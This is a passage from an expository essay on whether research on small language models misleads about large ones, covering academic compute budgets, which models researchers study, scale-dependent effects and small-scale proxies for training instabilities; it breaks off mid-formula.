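# Do small models mislead? Large-model phenomena and the limits of academic compute

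## What academic budgets reach, and which models academics study

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, numbers that are adjusted gradually during training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Companies build those models, but universities publish most of the open research. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined some 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models). They traced 4,851 of the papers to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies.

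Very few university groups can train a model close in size to a commercial one. The rest train small models or download models that others trained, and rely on the results carrying over. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because certain behaviours appear only in large models or work differently there. Others answer that small models are good enough for many questions, if the questions are chosen carefully. Limited resources are only part of the reason academics study small models, though the debate starts from the claim that they have no choice.

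### The arithmetic of scale

"Scale" is a slippery word in this literature. It can mean the number of parameters, the amount of text a model trains on, or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that the training takes. Researchers count text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, a rule of thumb ties the quantities together:

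training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four more.

Compute measures the effort that goes into training, but not the result. Researchers usually measure the result by pretraining loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions on text, where lower is better. The loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute depends on its hyperparameters, the training settings that the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). Finding good hyperparameters takes trial runs, so a research project uses more compute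 than training the final model alone.

By this rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11, or about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, some 280,000 times more. This outside estimate could be off by a fair margin, but no plausible error would close a gap of five orders of magnitude, and later models may well have widened it.

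Running a model, unlike training it, needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Ten million tokens of prompts are enough for many experiments, and running them through a model of 405 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than half a percent of the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model above. Inspecting a model means recording its internal values as it runs, or overwriting some of them to see how the output changes. This takes about as much compute as running the model, or perhaps three times as much if the method needs a backward pass.

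Memory is the main obstacle to running very large models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, while a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does nearly all of this work) typically holds 80. A group with enough GPUs to hold a very large model for an afternoon can study it in depth, even if the group could never have trained it. Much of the debate about academic compute conflates being able to study a large model with being able to train one.

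### What university researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the hardware available to academic AI researchers. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and spread by word of mouth, on Twitter and through Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% used clusters where they could not run a job on more than one machine. Most used their GPUs to run models, adapt existing ones or train small ones. Only 17% reported pretraining a language model or similar system from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

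Fifty volunteers is a small sample, and people annoyed with their cluster may be more likely to answer a survey about it. But two larger counts gave similar results. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs in accepted foundation-model papers. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the median paper's largest setup had a rated speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to that of four Nvidia A100 chips. Of the 2025 papers that stated a number of GPUs, 35.9% used one or two and 11.7% used nine or more.

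Both counts include papers from industry, and both depend on what authors choose to disclose. About half of the 2025 papers in Chen and colleagues' set gave a usable GPU model and number. In Hao and colleagues' set, only about one in six papers stated a number, and when the team asked first authors, 46.4% reported more GPUs than their paper mentioned, often for unpublished experiments. The true median may therefore be somewhat above four GPUs, but it is not forty.

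Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out what such hardware can train. Their main example is Pythia-1B, which the non-profit EleutherAI trained on 64 GPUs in three days. The model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, close to the worked example above. Khandelwal and colleagues report that four A100s can replicate the training with the original hyperparameters in 18 days, compared with 41 days for an untuned setup. They save this time through software, by compiling the model, using faster attention routines, and freeing memory so that each GPU can process more text at once.

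The 18-day figure is an extrapolation, so "replicate" overstates what the team did. They timed three forward-and-backward passes and three parameter updates on random data, then multiplied up to the full length of the training. The result is suspiciously close to the hardware's limit. By the paper's own figures, Pythia-1B takes 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP and an A100 is rated at 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, so four of them would need 17.7 days at full rated speed. Real training tends to reach a third to a half of that speed. At 40%, the job takes about 44 days, near the paper's untuned figure, so a group planning such a run would probably need to allow more than a month. This doesn't undermine the paper's broader point that a patient academic group can train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, which many people had assumed it could not.

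Beyond that size, training quickly becomes impractical. On the same four A100s, the paper's estimate is 71 days for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and 170 days for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Even eight H100s, a faster chip that only a tenth of respondents could use, would need 32 days for the larger model. And 300 billion tokens is a small amount of training text by current standards. OLMo-1B, an open model about the same size as Pythia-1B, was trained on ten times as many tokens, which takes ten times as long.

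US universities' computing capacity is growing, but more slowly than that of national laboratories and industry. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, compared large clusters across the three sectors, including about fifty leading universities. They counted only installations with at least 100 GPUs or 100 trillion operations per second. They estimated yearly growth at about 18% for universities, 43% for national facilities and 78% for industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply university capacity by 2.3, national capacity by 6 and industrial capacity by 18. The rates are rough because "industry" includes aerospace and pharmaceutical clusters as well as AI companies, and much of the industrial hardware is proprietary.

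More recent figures support this. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling about every five months, or increasing more than fivefold each year. (This rate is for single models, while Shu and colleagues track whole clusters, so the 18% figure is not directly comparable.) Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia. In 2023, universities had still produced 15 notable models to industry's 51, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024).

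The same Stanford brief notes that Princeton announced it would buy 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Three hundred H100s make a large cluster for a university. A project that used all of them for three months, at 40% of their rated speed, could perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 400 times the compute used to train Pythia-1B and one seven-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. But no single project gets all of them for three months. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) surveyed Australian universities and found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active cluster users, or about one for every three people.

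Besides money, power and cooling limit academic computing. In EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026), Steven Goodman, a technology director at Marquette University, points out that a rack of current AI chips can draw 60 to 100 kilowatts, while older academic data centres were designed for 5 to 15. A university that can afford the chips may still have to rebuild its power supply and cooling. Goodman is arguing for investment in such infrastructure, but the engineering problem is real. Shared national machines mostly serve people at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class in the US. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that they made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

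### Which models end up under the microscope

The best-known count of which models academics actually study covers interpretability, the field that looks inside trained models to find out how they produce their answers. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field. They removed works published before 2019, surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments on models, and papers that studied only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each, they noted the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

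More capable open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had begun to appear by February 2023, but 60.6% of the papers since then still used models that score below 40%. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight release had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in the research papers; by 2024, it had 10.3 times as many.

These numbers don't prove that academics study only toy models, though they circulate as proof of it. All 184 papers come from the references of a single survey, and surveys cite work that helps explain a field, which favours classic results on well-known small models. Dropping custom models has the opposite effect, because it removes the tiny networks that researchers train for a single experiment. Some scores are also guesses. When a model had no MMLU result, the team filled in the score of a model with a similar parameter count. This mostly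 affected older models of the BERT type (BERT is a text-reading model that Google released in 2018). And a low score does not always mean a small model. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, scored about 34%, which would place it among the weak models here, although it is far larger than anything the respondents to the academic survey had trained.

Most importantly, the count cannot show why researchers chose the models they did. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers may be the reason, but they were presenting a system designed to remove those barriers.

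*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) provides a newer count, covering 337 papers, up to July 2025, on what transformers know about syntax. BERT alone accounts for 30% of all the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The standard BERT models have between 110 and 340 million parameters. Because the review pools papers since 2018, it describes the accumulated literature more than current practice, and Graichen and colleagues see the field moving towards a broader choice of models. Model use is less concentrated outside interpretability. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama family was the most used in foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024. However, Llama models range from about a billion to 405 billion parameters, and a count by family doesn't show which sizes researchers used.

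Benchmarks are another indication of what range of model sizes the field treats as normal. *MIB* (2025), which compares interpretability methods, provides results on four models chosen to span sizes and levels of capability: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The smallest, GPT-2 Small, dates from 2019 and has about 120 million parameters, and the largest has 8 billion.

### How far budgets force the choice

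The typical academic setup of four A100s has 320 gigabytes of memory, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140. Academics can therefore run and inspect a model almost nine times larger than the largest in that benchmark, so budget limits don't explain why some still study BERT, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

Academics also have reasons other than limited compute to study small models. Experiments on a small model finish in minutes, so a PhD student can run hundreds. A well-studied model lets researchers build on each other's results. Some researchers want control over training itself. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which studies whether language models can learn artificial languages unlike any human one, defends its use of GPT-2 Small by comparing the model to a laboratory mouse. It argues that an experimenter can control the model's training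 precisely, and that its weakness is useful because a very powerful model might learn any language by brute memorization. Even if this is a bad reason to choose a small model, more GPUs would not change the choice.

Incentives also push academics slightly toward small models. In Chen and colleagues' data, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of reported GPU capacity in 2020–2023 but only 27–32% of citations. Researchers can evidently earn recognition with modest hardware. But citations measure attention, and a widely cited result about a small model can still be wrong about large ones.

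Large models are now available to researchers who want to study them. Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion in December of that year. Unlike a dense model, DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token. It therefore takes little compute to run for its size, but a researcher still needs memory for all of its parameters, and budgets limit how much memory is available. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. It needs at least two such servers, and researchers need the skill to split the model across them and make their experimental code work on the pieces. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory, but it alters the internal values that interpretability researchers want to measure.

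The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built with funding from the US National Science Foundation, addresses this problem by letting researchers share a large model that stays loaded on a cluster. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a software library called NNsight, which records the steps without carrying them out. The steps might be to run a prompt, read the values at layer 16, set three of them to 10, and save the output. NNsight sends these steps to the cluster, which runs them as part of the model's own computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. In the team's demonstration, changing three values in this way makes an 8-billion-parameter Llama continue "The truth is the" with something like "lie". Many people can use one loaded model at once because their experiments don't change its shared parameters.

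In the team's tests on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, larger models took longer to load on one's own cluster, while the remote service added a roughly constant delay. The service was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. The team ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a feasibility study of a similar service in Europe, with computing time from a university centre in Erlangen. Researchers who use such services can study only the models that the host keeps loaded, and the host can afford to serve only a limited number of users.

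Some public and non-profit institutions also train models at scale. A Swiss respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey was looking forward to a national pool of GPUs, reported in the paper as 10,000 H100s. That initiative produced Apertus, a family of open models that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In the US, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 later that year, with up to 32 billion parameters, together with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Marin, a project that began at Stanford, has trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and keeps a public log of its experiments, including failures, as they happen. The 6-times rule can be used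 to compare the training compute of these models with that of the others.

| Training run | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 1-billion-parameter run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1 |
| 300 H100s for three months at 40% of rated speed | 7 × 10^23 | 400 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters, 5–6 trillion tokens | 10^24 | 600 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | 3,500 |
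| Grok 4 (outside estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 280,000 |

An academic research group can train only small models, but a country that pools its machines can train larger ones, such as Apertus. Even Apertus used about one-eightieth of the training compute of Grok 4. A researcher can still study how an internal feature develops during the training of a 32-billion-parameter model by downloading the checkpoints of OLMo 3.

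That researcher cannot change something and train the model again. A public training run has one set of hyperparameters and one random starting point. To find out whether a training method works, or whether a behaviour comes from the data or from the learning rate, one has to train several models that differ only in that respect. Five settings with three random starts each make fifteen runs. At the size of Pythia-1B, these would occupy four A100s for 270 days on the optimistic estimate. Fifteen runs the size of Apertus would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks for reward, has the same problem, and one systematic study of it can take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. Pretraining comparisons are accordingly rare in published work. Of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues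 classified, 13.3% dealt with pretraining, and these were the only group that used significantly more GPUs than the others.

More hardware would not let academics study the inside of closed models. Anyone can pay to send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers, but only the company can see the model's internal values. Outsiders therefore have to study open models and argue by analogy about closed ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that companies could offer a service like NDIF without giving away the parameters, and that Anthropic has had a tool of this kind, called Garçon, for its own staff.

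### Missing, changed and vanishing effects

A study of small models can mislead about large ones in more than one way, and the remedy depends on which.

A *missing effect* is a phenomenon in large models that researchers cannot observe by studying small ones. In OpenAI's 2020 results for GPT-3, the full model of 175 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version did so less than 10% of the time. A researcher with only the smaller model would have had almost nothing to study. Wei and colleagues later used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Detecting a missing effect mostly requires running a large model, which researchers can do with either open weights or commercial services.

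A *changed effect* is present at both scales but works differently in large models. GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and in 2022 researchers traced in some detail which of its parts do this. Much larger models complete the sentence too, but *MIB* warns that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from those of larger models with more training data. Comparing answers can't reveal such a difference, so researchers have to examine the large model's internals, which academics can do for open-weight models but not for closed ones.

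A *vanishing effect* is a result found in small models that shrinks, disappears or reverses in large ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* reports a possible example. It interprets GPT-2 Small as revealing a built-in preference for some kinds of language over others, and predicts that the contrast would be much less obvious in far more powerful models, which could learn the impossible languages too. The paper does not test this prediction. A proper test would require training a series of increasingly large models on the same artificial languages, and academic budgets run out first on this kind of experiment.

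## The case that small-model research misleads

Critics of small-model research hold that missing, changed and vanishing effects are common enough to distort what the field believes about language models. No single author makes the whole case. Parts of it come from writers on forecasting, on citation habits, on AI safety and on the economics of computing. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

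1. Some behaviours of language models change with scale.
2. Academics mostly study models below the scale at which those behaviours change.
3. Academics nonetheless state their findings about "language models" in general.
4. So the published literature errs in a consistent direction.

This argument includes two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that some findings from small models do not carry over to large ones, which a single good example would establish. The stronger claim is that these failures are systematic and go unnoticed. No number of examples can establish this, because every example is a failure that somebody noticed.

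### Behaviour that changes with scale

The best-known defence of premise 1 is *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. It is part of a series of posts called "More Is Different for AI", a phrase taken from a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can produce a new kind of phenomenon. For example, enough uranium in one place sustains a chain reaction, while a small amount does not. Steinhardt calls any such qualitative change emergence, and reserves "phase transition" for the sudden ones. An *Appendix* to the series gives the example of eyes. Fruit flies see about as poorly as an animal with eyes can, yet their eyes have 16,000 cells, so a biologist who could study only organisms of a few hundred cells would never come across an eye.

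His main example from language models is in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. Nobody had trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models to translate this way, but their scores rose from about 5 at 100 million parameters to about 25 at 400 million. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

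The same post has an older example that fits the worry about academic research even better. Simple algorithms tend to beat neural networks when data and compute are scarce, but fall far behind when both are plentiful. A researcher who compared the two on a 1990 budget would have correctly found the simple algorithms better, but the result would later have reversed. This happened in machine translation, where neural networks made most of the work on phrase-based systems obsolete, including years of task-specific engineering.

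This is enough to support the weak claim, and Steinhardt doesn't go much further. He criticises forecasting AI by extending current trends, and concedes that selection and recency probably affect his list of examples. The *Appendix* also refers to his argument that empirical findings often generalise despite emergence.

To show that scale causes a change, researchers need to compare models that differ only in scale, using the same measurement. The GPT-3 models come close, since they share a design and training text. In the history of machine translation, the algorithms, data and hardware all changed together, so it can't isolate the effect of scale. Even within one family of models, researchers dispute whether an apparent jump comes from scale or from the way they score the task.

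Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies premise 1 to safety research. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that "large models are qualitatively different from smaller models" and gave this as a major reason for its own existence. It offered four more specific arguments:

- The most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by a written set of principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
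- Researchers need to learn how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide compelling evidence of it.

The argument about how properties change with size is a reason to study small models as well as large ones, since a trend needs points at both ends. The other three arguments concern effects that small models lack, and within that scope they are hard to dispute. A group whose models cannot follow a written principle can't find out whether Constitutional AI works. But what counts as a large model changes over time. Academics can now download models more capable than any on sale in March 2023, so they can run many of the experiments Anthropic had in mind without working at a frontier company. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the conclusion, because it was building frontier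 models and needed a safety rationale for doing so. It did acknowledge that safety research at the frontier may speed up the deployment of dangerous systems.

### Where academics work

Much data supports Premise 2, including Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' count of weak models in interpretability papers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines who builds large models, defined as the top quarter by training compute among models of the same period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and academic institutions alone built one. Academics turned to models that companies gave away. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives more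 than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

However, "academics" covers very unequal groups. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which introduced the term "compute divide", examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities had both increased their presence since deep learning took off in 2012. The divide is between large firms and universities outside the top 50.

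None of these counts establishes premise 2, because the premise also depends on the scale at which a given behaviour changes, which varies enormously. In Steinhardt's translation example, the jump ends at about 400 million parameters. GPT-3's models trained on some 300 billion tokens, so by the 6-times rule, training a model of that size on as many tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than half the compute of Pythia-1B. A patient academic group could train models on both sides of the change. The jump in three-digit addition, by contrast, came at model sizes that academics can run but not train.

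Sometimes a change in behaviour depends on training time rather than model size. Steinhardt also cites "grokking", which researchers reported in 2021. Networks learning small logic and arithmetic problems reached perfect accuracy on their training examples after 1,000 steps but failed almost completely on new ones. After about 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. A researcher who stopped early would have missed this, but could have found it by training the same small network for longer. Premise 2 therefore has to be shown separately for each behaviour, by finding where the change happens and checking which models the relevant papers used.

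### From one model to "language models"

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, provides the best evidence for premise 3. He uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are. In one of his cases, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed in 2017 that small additions to a reading-comprehension test could fool the leading systems without fooling people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test but 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, the model XLNet-Base scored 69 on that version, halving the error. Papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks in general, including an award-winning 2020 paper that used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

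Jia and Liang described their own systems correctly, but papers citing them introduced the mistake. Bowman argues that such mistakes are likely because analysis lags behind new models. He sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 language-processing conference. None examined a model released since the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who compared the latest successes with the latest analyses would unknowingly be looking at different generations of models.

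Bowman's evidence is about old and weak models, though, which are not quite the same as small ones. XLNet-Base is about as large as the smaller standard BERT, yet it did better on the altered reading test. DeBERTa differs from BERT in design and training too. Budgets didn't force researchers to use older models in these cases, either. Bowman points out that they could have run most BERT analyses on newer models with a nearly identical interface. His examples show that researchers extend findings to models they didn't study, but they don't show that size made those extensions wrong.

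Authors do this partly because the field has no agreed rule against it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that interpretability researchers want general conclusions but work on particular models, and that nobody has defined a representative sample of language models. A psychologist can at least name the population that a sample of students is supposed to represent.

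Trott's own experiment shows that whether a small-model finding carries over to larger models depends on which property is studied. He tracked a simple component, attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starts. These heads appeared in all four sizes after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and directed more of their attention to the preceding token. Their position within the network was much less consistent, so a claim about when they develop would carry over better than a claim about where they sit. The study ran on a laptop, and its results don't show whether the pattern continues beyond 410 million parameters.

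Biologists have faced this problem for longer. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel on inferences from laboratory animals to people. Steel uses the term "simple induction" for assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason why it should not. Perversely, the less researchers know about the differences, the more freely this policy lets them extrapolate. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers using simple induction from mice would have concluded that aflatoxins were harmless to humans.

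Researchers study the animal because they can't fully study the human, which makes it hard to check that the two work alike in the relevant respects. If they already knew enough about the human to justify the inference, they would hardly need the animal. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Toxicologists avoided this problem by comparing parts of the process. They found that mice break down the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not, which made the rat the better guide to humans. Language-model researchers can make such comparisons on large open-weight models, but not on closed ones.

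### Noise and bias

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the errors in small-model findings could cancel out. Suppose each small-model result equals the corresponding large-model result plus noise that averages zero. Small models then overstate some effects and understate others. Any one paper may be badly wrong, but the average error shrinks as papers accumulate, and a sensible reader simply trusts each result a little less.

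The argument also assumes that researchers study the effects they can observe in their models. In an invented example, 40 of 100 possible effects occur in both small and large models, 30 only in small ones and 30 only in large ones. Researchers with small models can find 70 of these effects, but not the 30 that occur only in large models. If they assume that all 70 also occur in large models, they will be wrong about 30 of them. Ten times as many studies on small models would give stronger evidence for the same 70 effects but would not remove this bias.

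Whether the bias consistently runs in one direction depends on which effects small and large models don't share. Because small models are weak, many behaviors found only in them are mistakes, and many found only in large models are abilities. A literature built on small models would then list too many failings and too few abilities, making large models look less capable than they are. Correction may also be uneven. Bowman remarks in a footnote that researchers deliberately repeat successes on each new generation of models but do not do the same for failures. Outdated failures can therefore stay in circulation for years after outdated successes have been replaced.

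This reasoning works better for claims about ability than for other claims. If large models complete a sentence by a different internal mechanism, a description based on GPT-2 Small is wrong about them, but it is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Other errors would be too optimistic. A training method that helps a small model may help a large one less, and the paper that introduced it would then have overstated its benefit. Bowman considers both hype and underclaiming real problems.

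The strong claim also says that failures go unnoticed. The compute divide may contribute to this, because the companies best placed to discover that a small-model result fails at scale may also be less inclined to share what they find. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academia will contribute less to research on large models and scrutinise company models less. They do not emphasise unshared failures or argue that academic findings mislead. However, they estimated that, among 94 NeurIPS papers introducing new models, all-academic groups released their code 81% of the time and all-industry groups about 32 percentage points less often. The sample is small, the estimate is imprecise, and withholding code is not the same as withholding a failed replication, but the difference makes it plausible that some failures stay inside companies.

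A direct test of the strong claim would be to take a random sample of published small-model findings, try to replicate each one on large models, and record how many failed and in which direction. None of the works above attempts this. They describe a believable mechanism for bias and give some telling examples, but they don't estimate how large the bias is.

### Whether hedges answer the charge

Researchers who work with small models usually know about the problem and say so. A recent example is *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026), which asks whether a model that meets the same material in two forms, such as two languages, learns it once or twice. Howe and Wingate created an extreme case by copying the model's whole vocabulary up to eight times and writing each portion of the training text in a different copy. The word "apple" in one copy had no visible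 connection to "apple" in another, although the copies followed identical patterns. An ideal learner would notice the patterns and pool what it learned, but the models largely failed to. With eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss. The penalty disappeared when matching words were given identical starting values, which shows that the models could share learning across copies but did not develop this ability on their own.

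Howe and Wingate refer to language models in their title and "LLMs", large language models, in their abstract, but their main experiments used models with 1.1 million to 0.98 billion parameters. In the limitations section, they write that "it is possible that compartmentalization disappears with scale, despite the evidence we cite". That evidence includes other researchers' studies in which much larger models fail to recall in one language facts they can recall in another, and Howe and Wingate concede that it does not confirm the hypothesis. They make no claim about larger models for their own experiment with English and Chinese. Compute limited the size of the models they could test. A single set of experiments at about a billion parameters took roughly 1,800 GPU-days, which would take 450 days on the four A100s of a typical academic group.

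It would be unfair to call this misleading, since the full paper makes clear what the evidence covers. But many readers see only the title and abstract, or a sentence in another paper, and Bowman's reading-comprehension case shows how easily these leave out which model was tested. The hedge also doesn't indicate how likely the effect is to disappear. Readers who see "this may not hold at scale" in every paper can allow for noise by widening the margin of error around each result, but to correct a bias they need to know its direction and size.

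Howe and Wingate give a general warning about scale, but their data support a more informative statement. Eight copies added roughly 0.4 to next-token loss both at 15 million parameters and at about a billion, so the effect shows no clear sign of fading over a 67-fold increase in size. This is modest evidence, because the runs at the larger size were few and had only one random start each, and the larger model saw far less text relative to its size. Still, it gives readers a trend to extrapolate from.

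Bowman proposes a stricter rule for reporting failures. Authors should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Howe and Wingate largely comply in the body of their paper, where they call their construction a worst case and give every model's size. If authors also followed the rule in abstracts and when citing others' work, premise 3 would be much weaker. The selection problem would remain, because a reporting rule doesn't help with effects that never appeared in the models studied.

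## The case that small models are adequate if used with care

Most researchers who defend small-model work accept that some behaviours change with scale. Steinhardt, who supplied some of the best examples of such changes, also argues in his post "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far" that findings often hold despite them. These positions are compatible because a new ability can appear in large models without overturning what researchers had learned about earlier abilities.

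Defenders of small models have two main replies to critics. The first is that effects known from large models usually have counterparts in small ones, which researchers can bring out with the right training conditions. The second is that a model's behavior depends on its training data, its training settings and the loss it reaches, and that the number of parameters matters only through these.

### Large-run failures in small models

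The best evidence for the first reply comes from research on unstable training runs. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, reproduced in small models two kinds of instability that teams had reported when training very large transformers. The large runs had become unstable even though the same hyperparameters had worked on smaller models, so the effect looked as if it were missing at small scale. Studying it at large scale is expensive because each failure uses up a large run.

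The first failure occurs in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw information from earlier ones. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each token it can look at. It then scores each pair:

attention logit = (query · key) / √(length of the query)

A function called softmax turns these logits into weights that add up to 1. If one logit is far above the rest, the model attends almost entirely to a single token. Researchers had seen logits grow this way, and training fail, in an image model with 22 billion parameters. They fixed the problem with qk-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys before the model multiplies them.

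Wortsman's team trained models from a few million parameters to 1.2 billion at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. At high learning rates, the attention logits grew and the loss diverged even in small models. This happened at lower learning rates in larger models. The failure had looked like a property of large models because a learning rate that was safe for a small model was too high for a large one. The remedy used for large models also worked in small ones, and with it even the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

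The second failure occurs at the model's output. The model gives every possible next token a logit y and converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(y_i) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_j) over all tokens j

Adding the same number to every logit changes Z, the sum of the exponentiated logits, but doesn't change the probabilities, so the ordinary training objective doesn't stop the logits from drifting. Google's PaLM team had reported that the logits could drift in their 540-billion-parameter model, and added a small penalty, 0.0001 × (log Z)², to pull log Z back towards zero. Wortsman and colleagues produced the same drift in a model with 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, and the same penalty stopped it.

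These small models count as proxies because the same internal quantity grows uncontrollably in them as in the large models, and the same remedy stops it. Divergence alone would be weak evidence, because almost any network diverges if the learning rate is high enough. Measurements on small models also predicted that a larger one would diverge. The team recorded the largest attention logit early in each run and found that every run in which it exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve across model sizes, which predicted that the next size up would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, which had 4.8 billion parameters, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

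They then tested whether a small model alone could have revealed how large attention logits can get before they cause harm. They forced logits of a chosen size on a network with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse when the logits were around 1,000, and by 10,000 the network did worse than it would have with all its attention and processing layers removed.

The same approach exposed a problem that was not well documented. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, sets the size of each parameter update roughly as follows:

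update = average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

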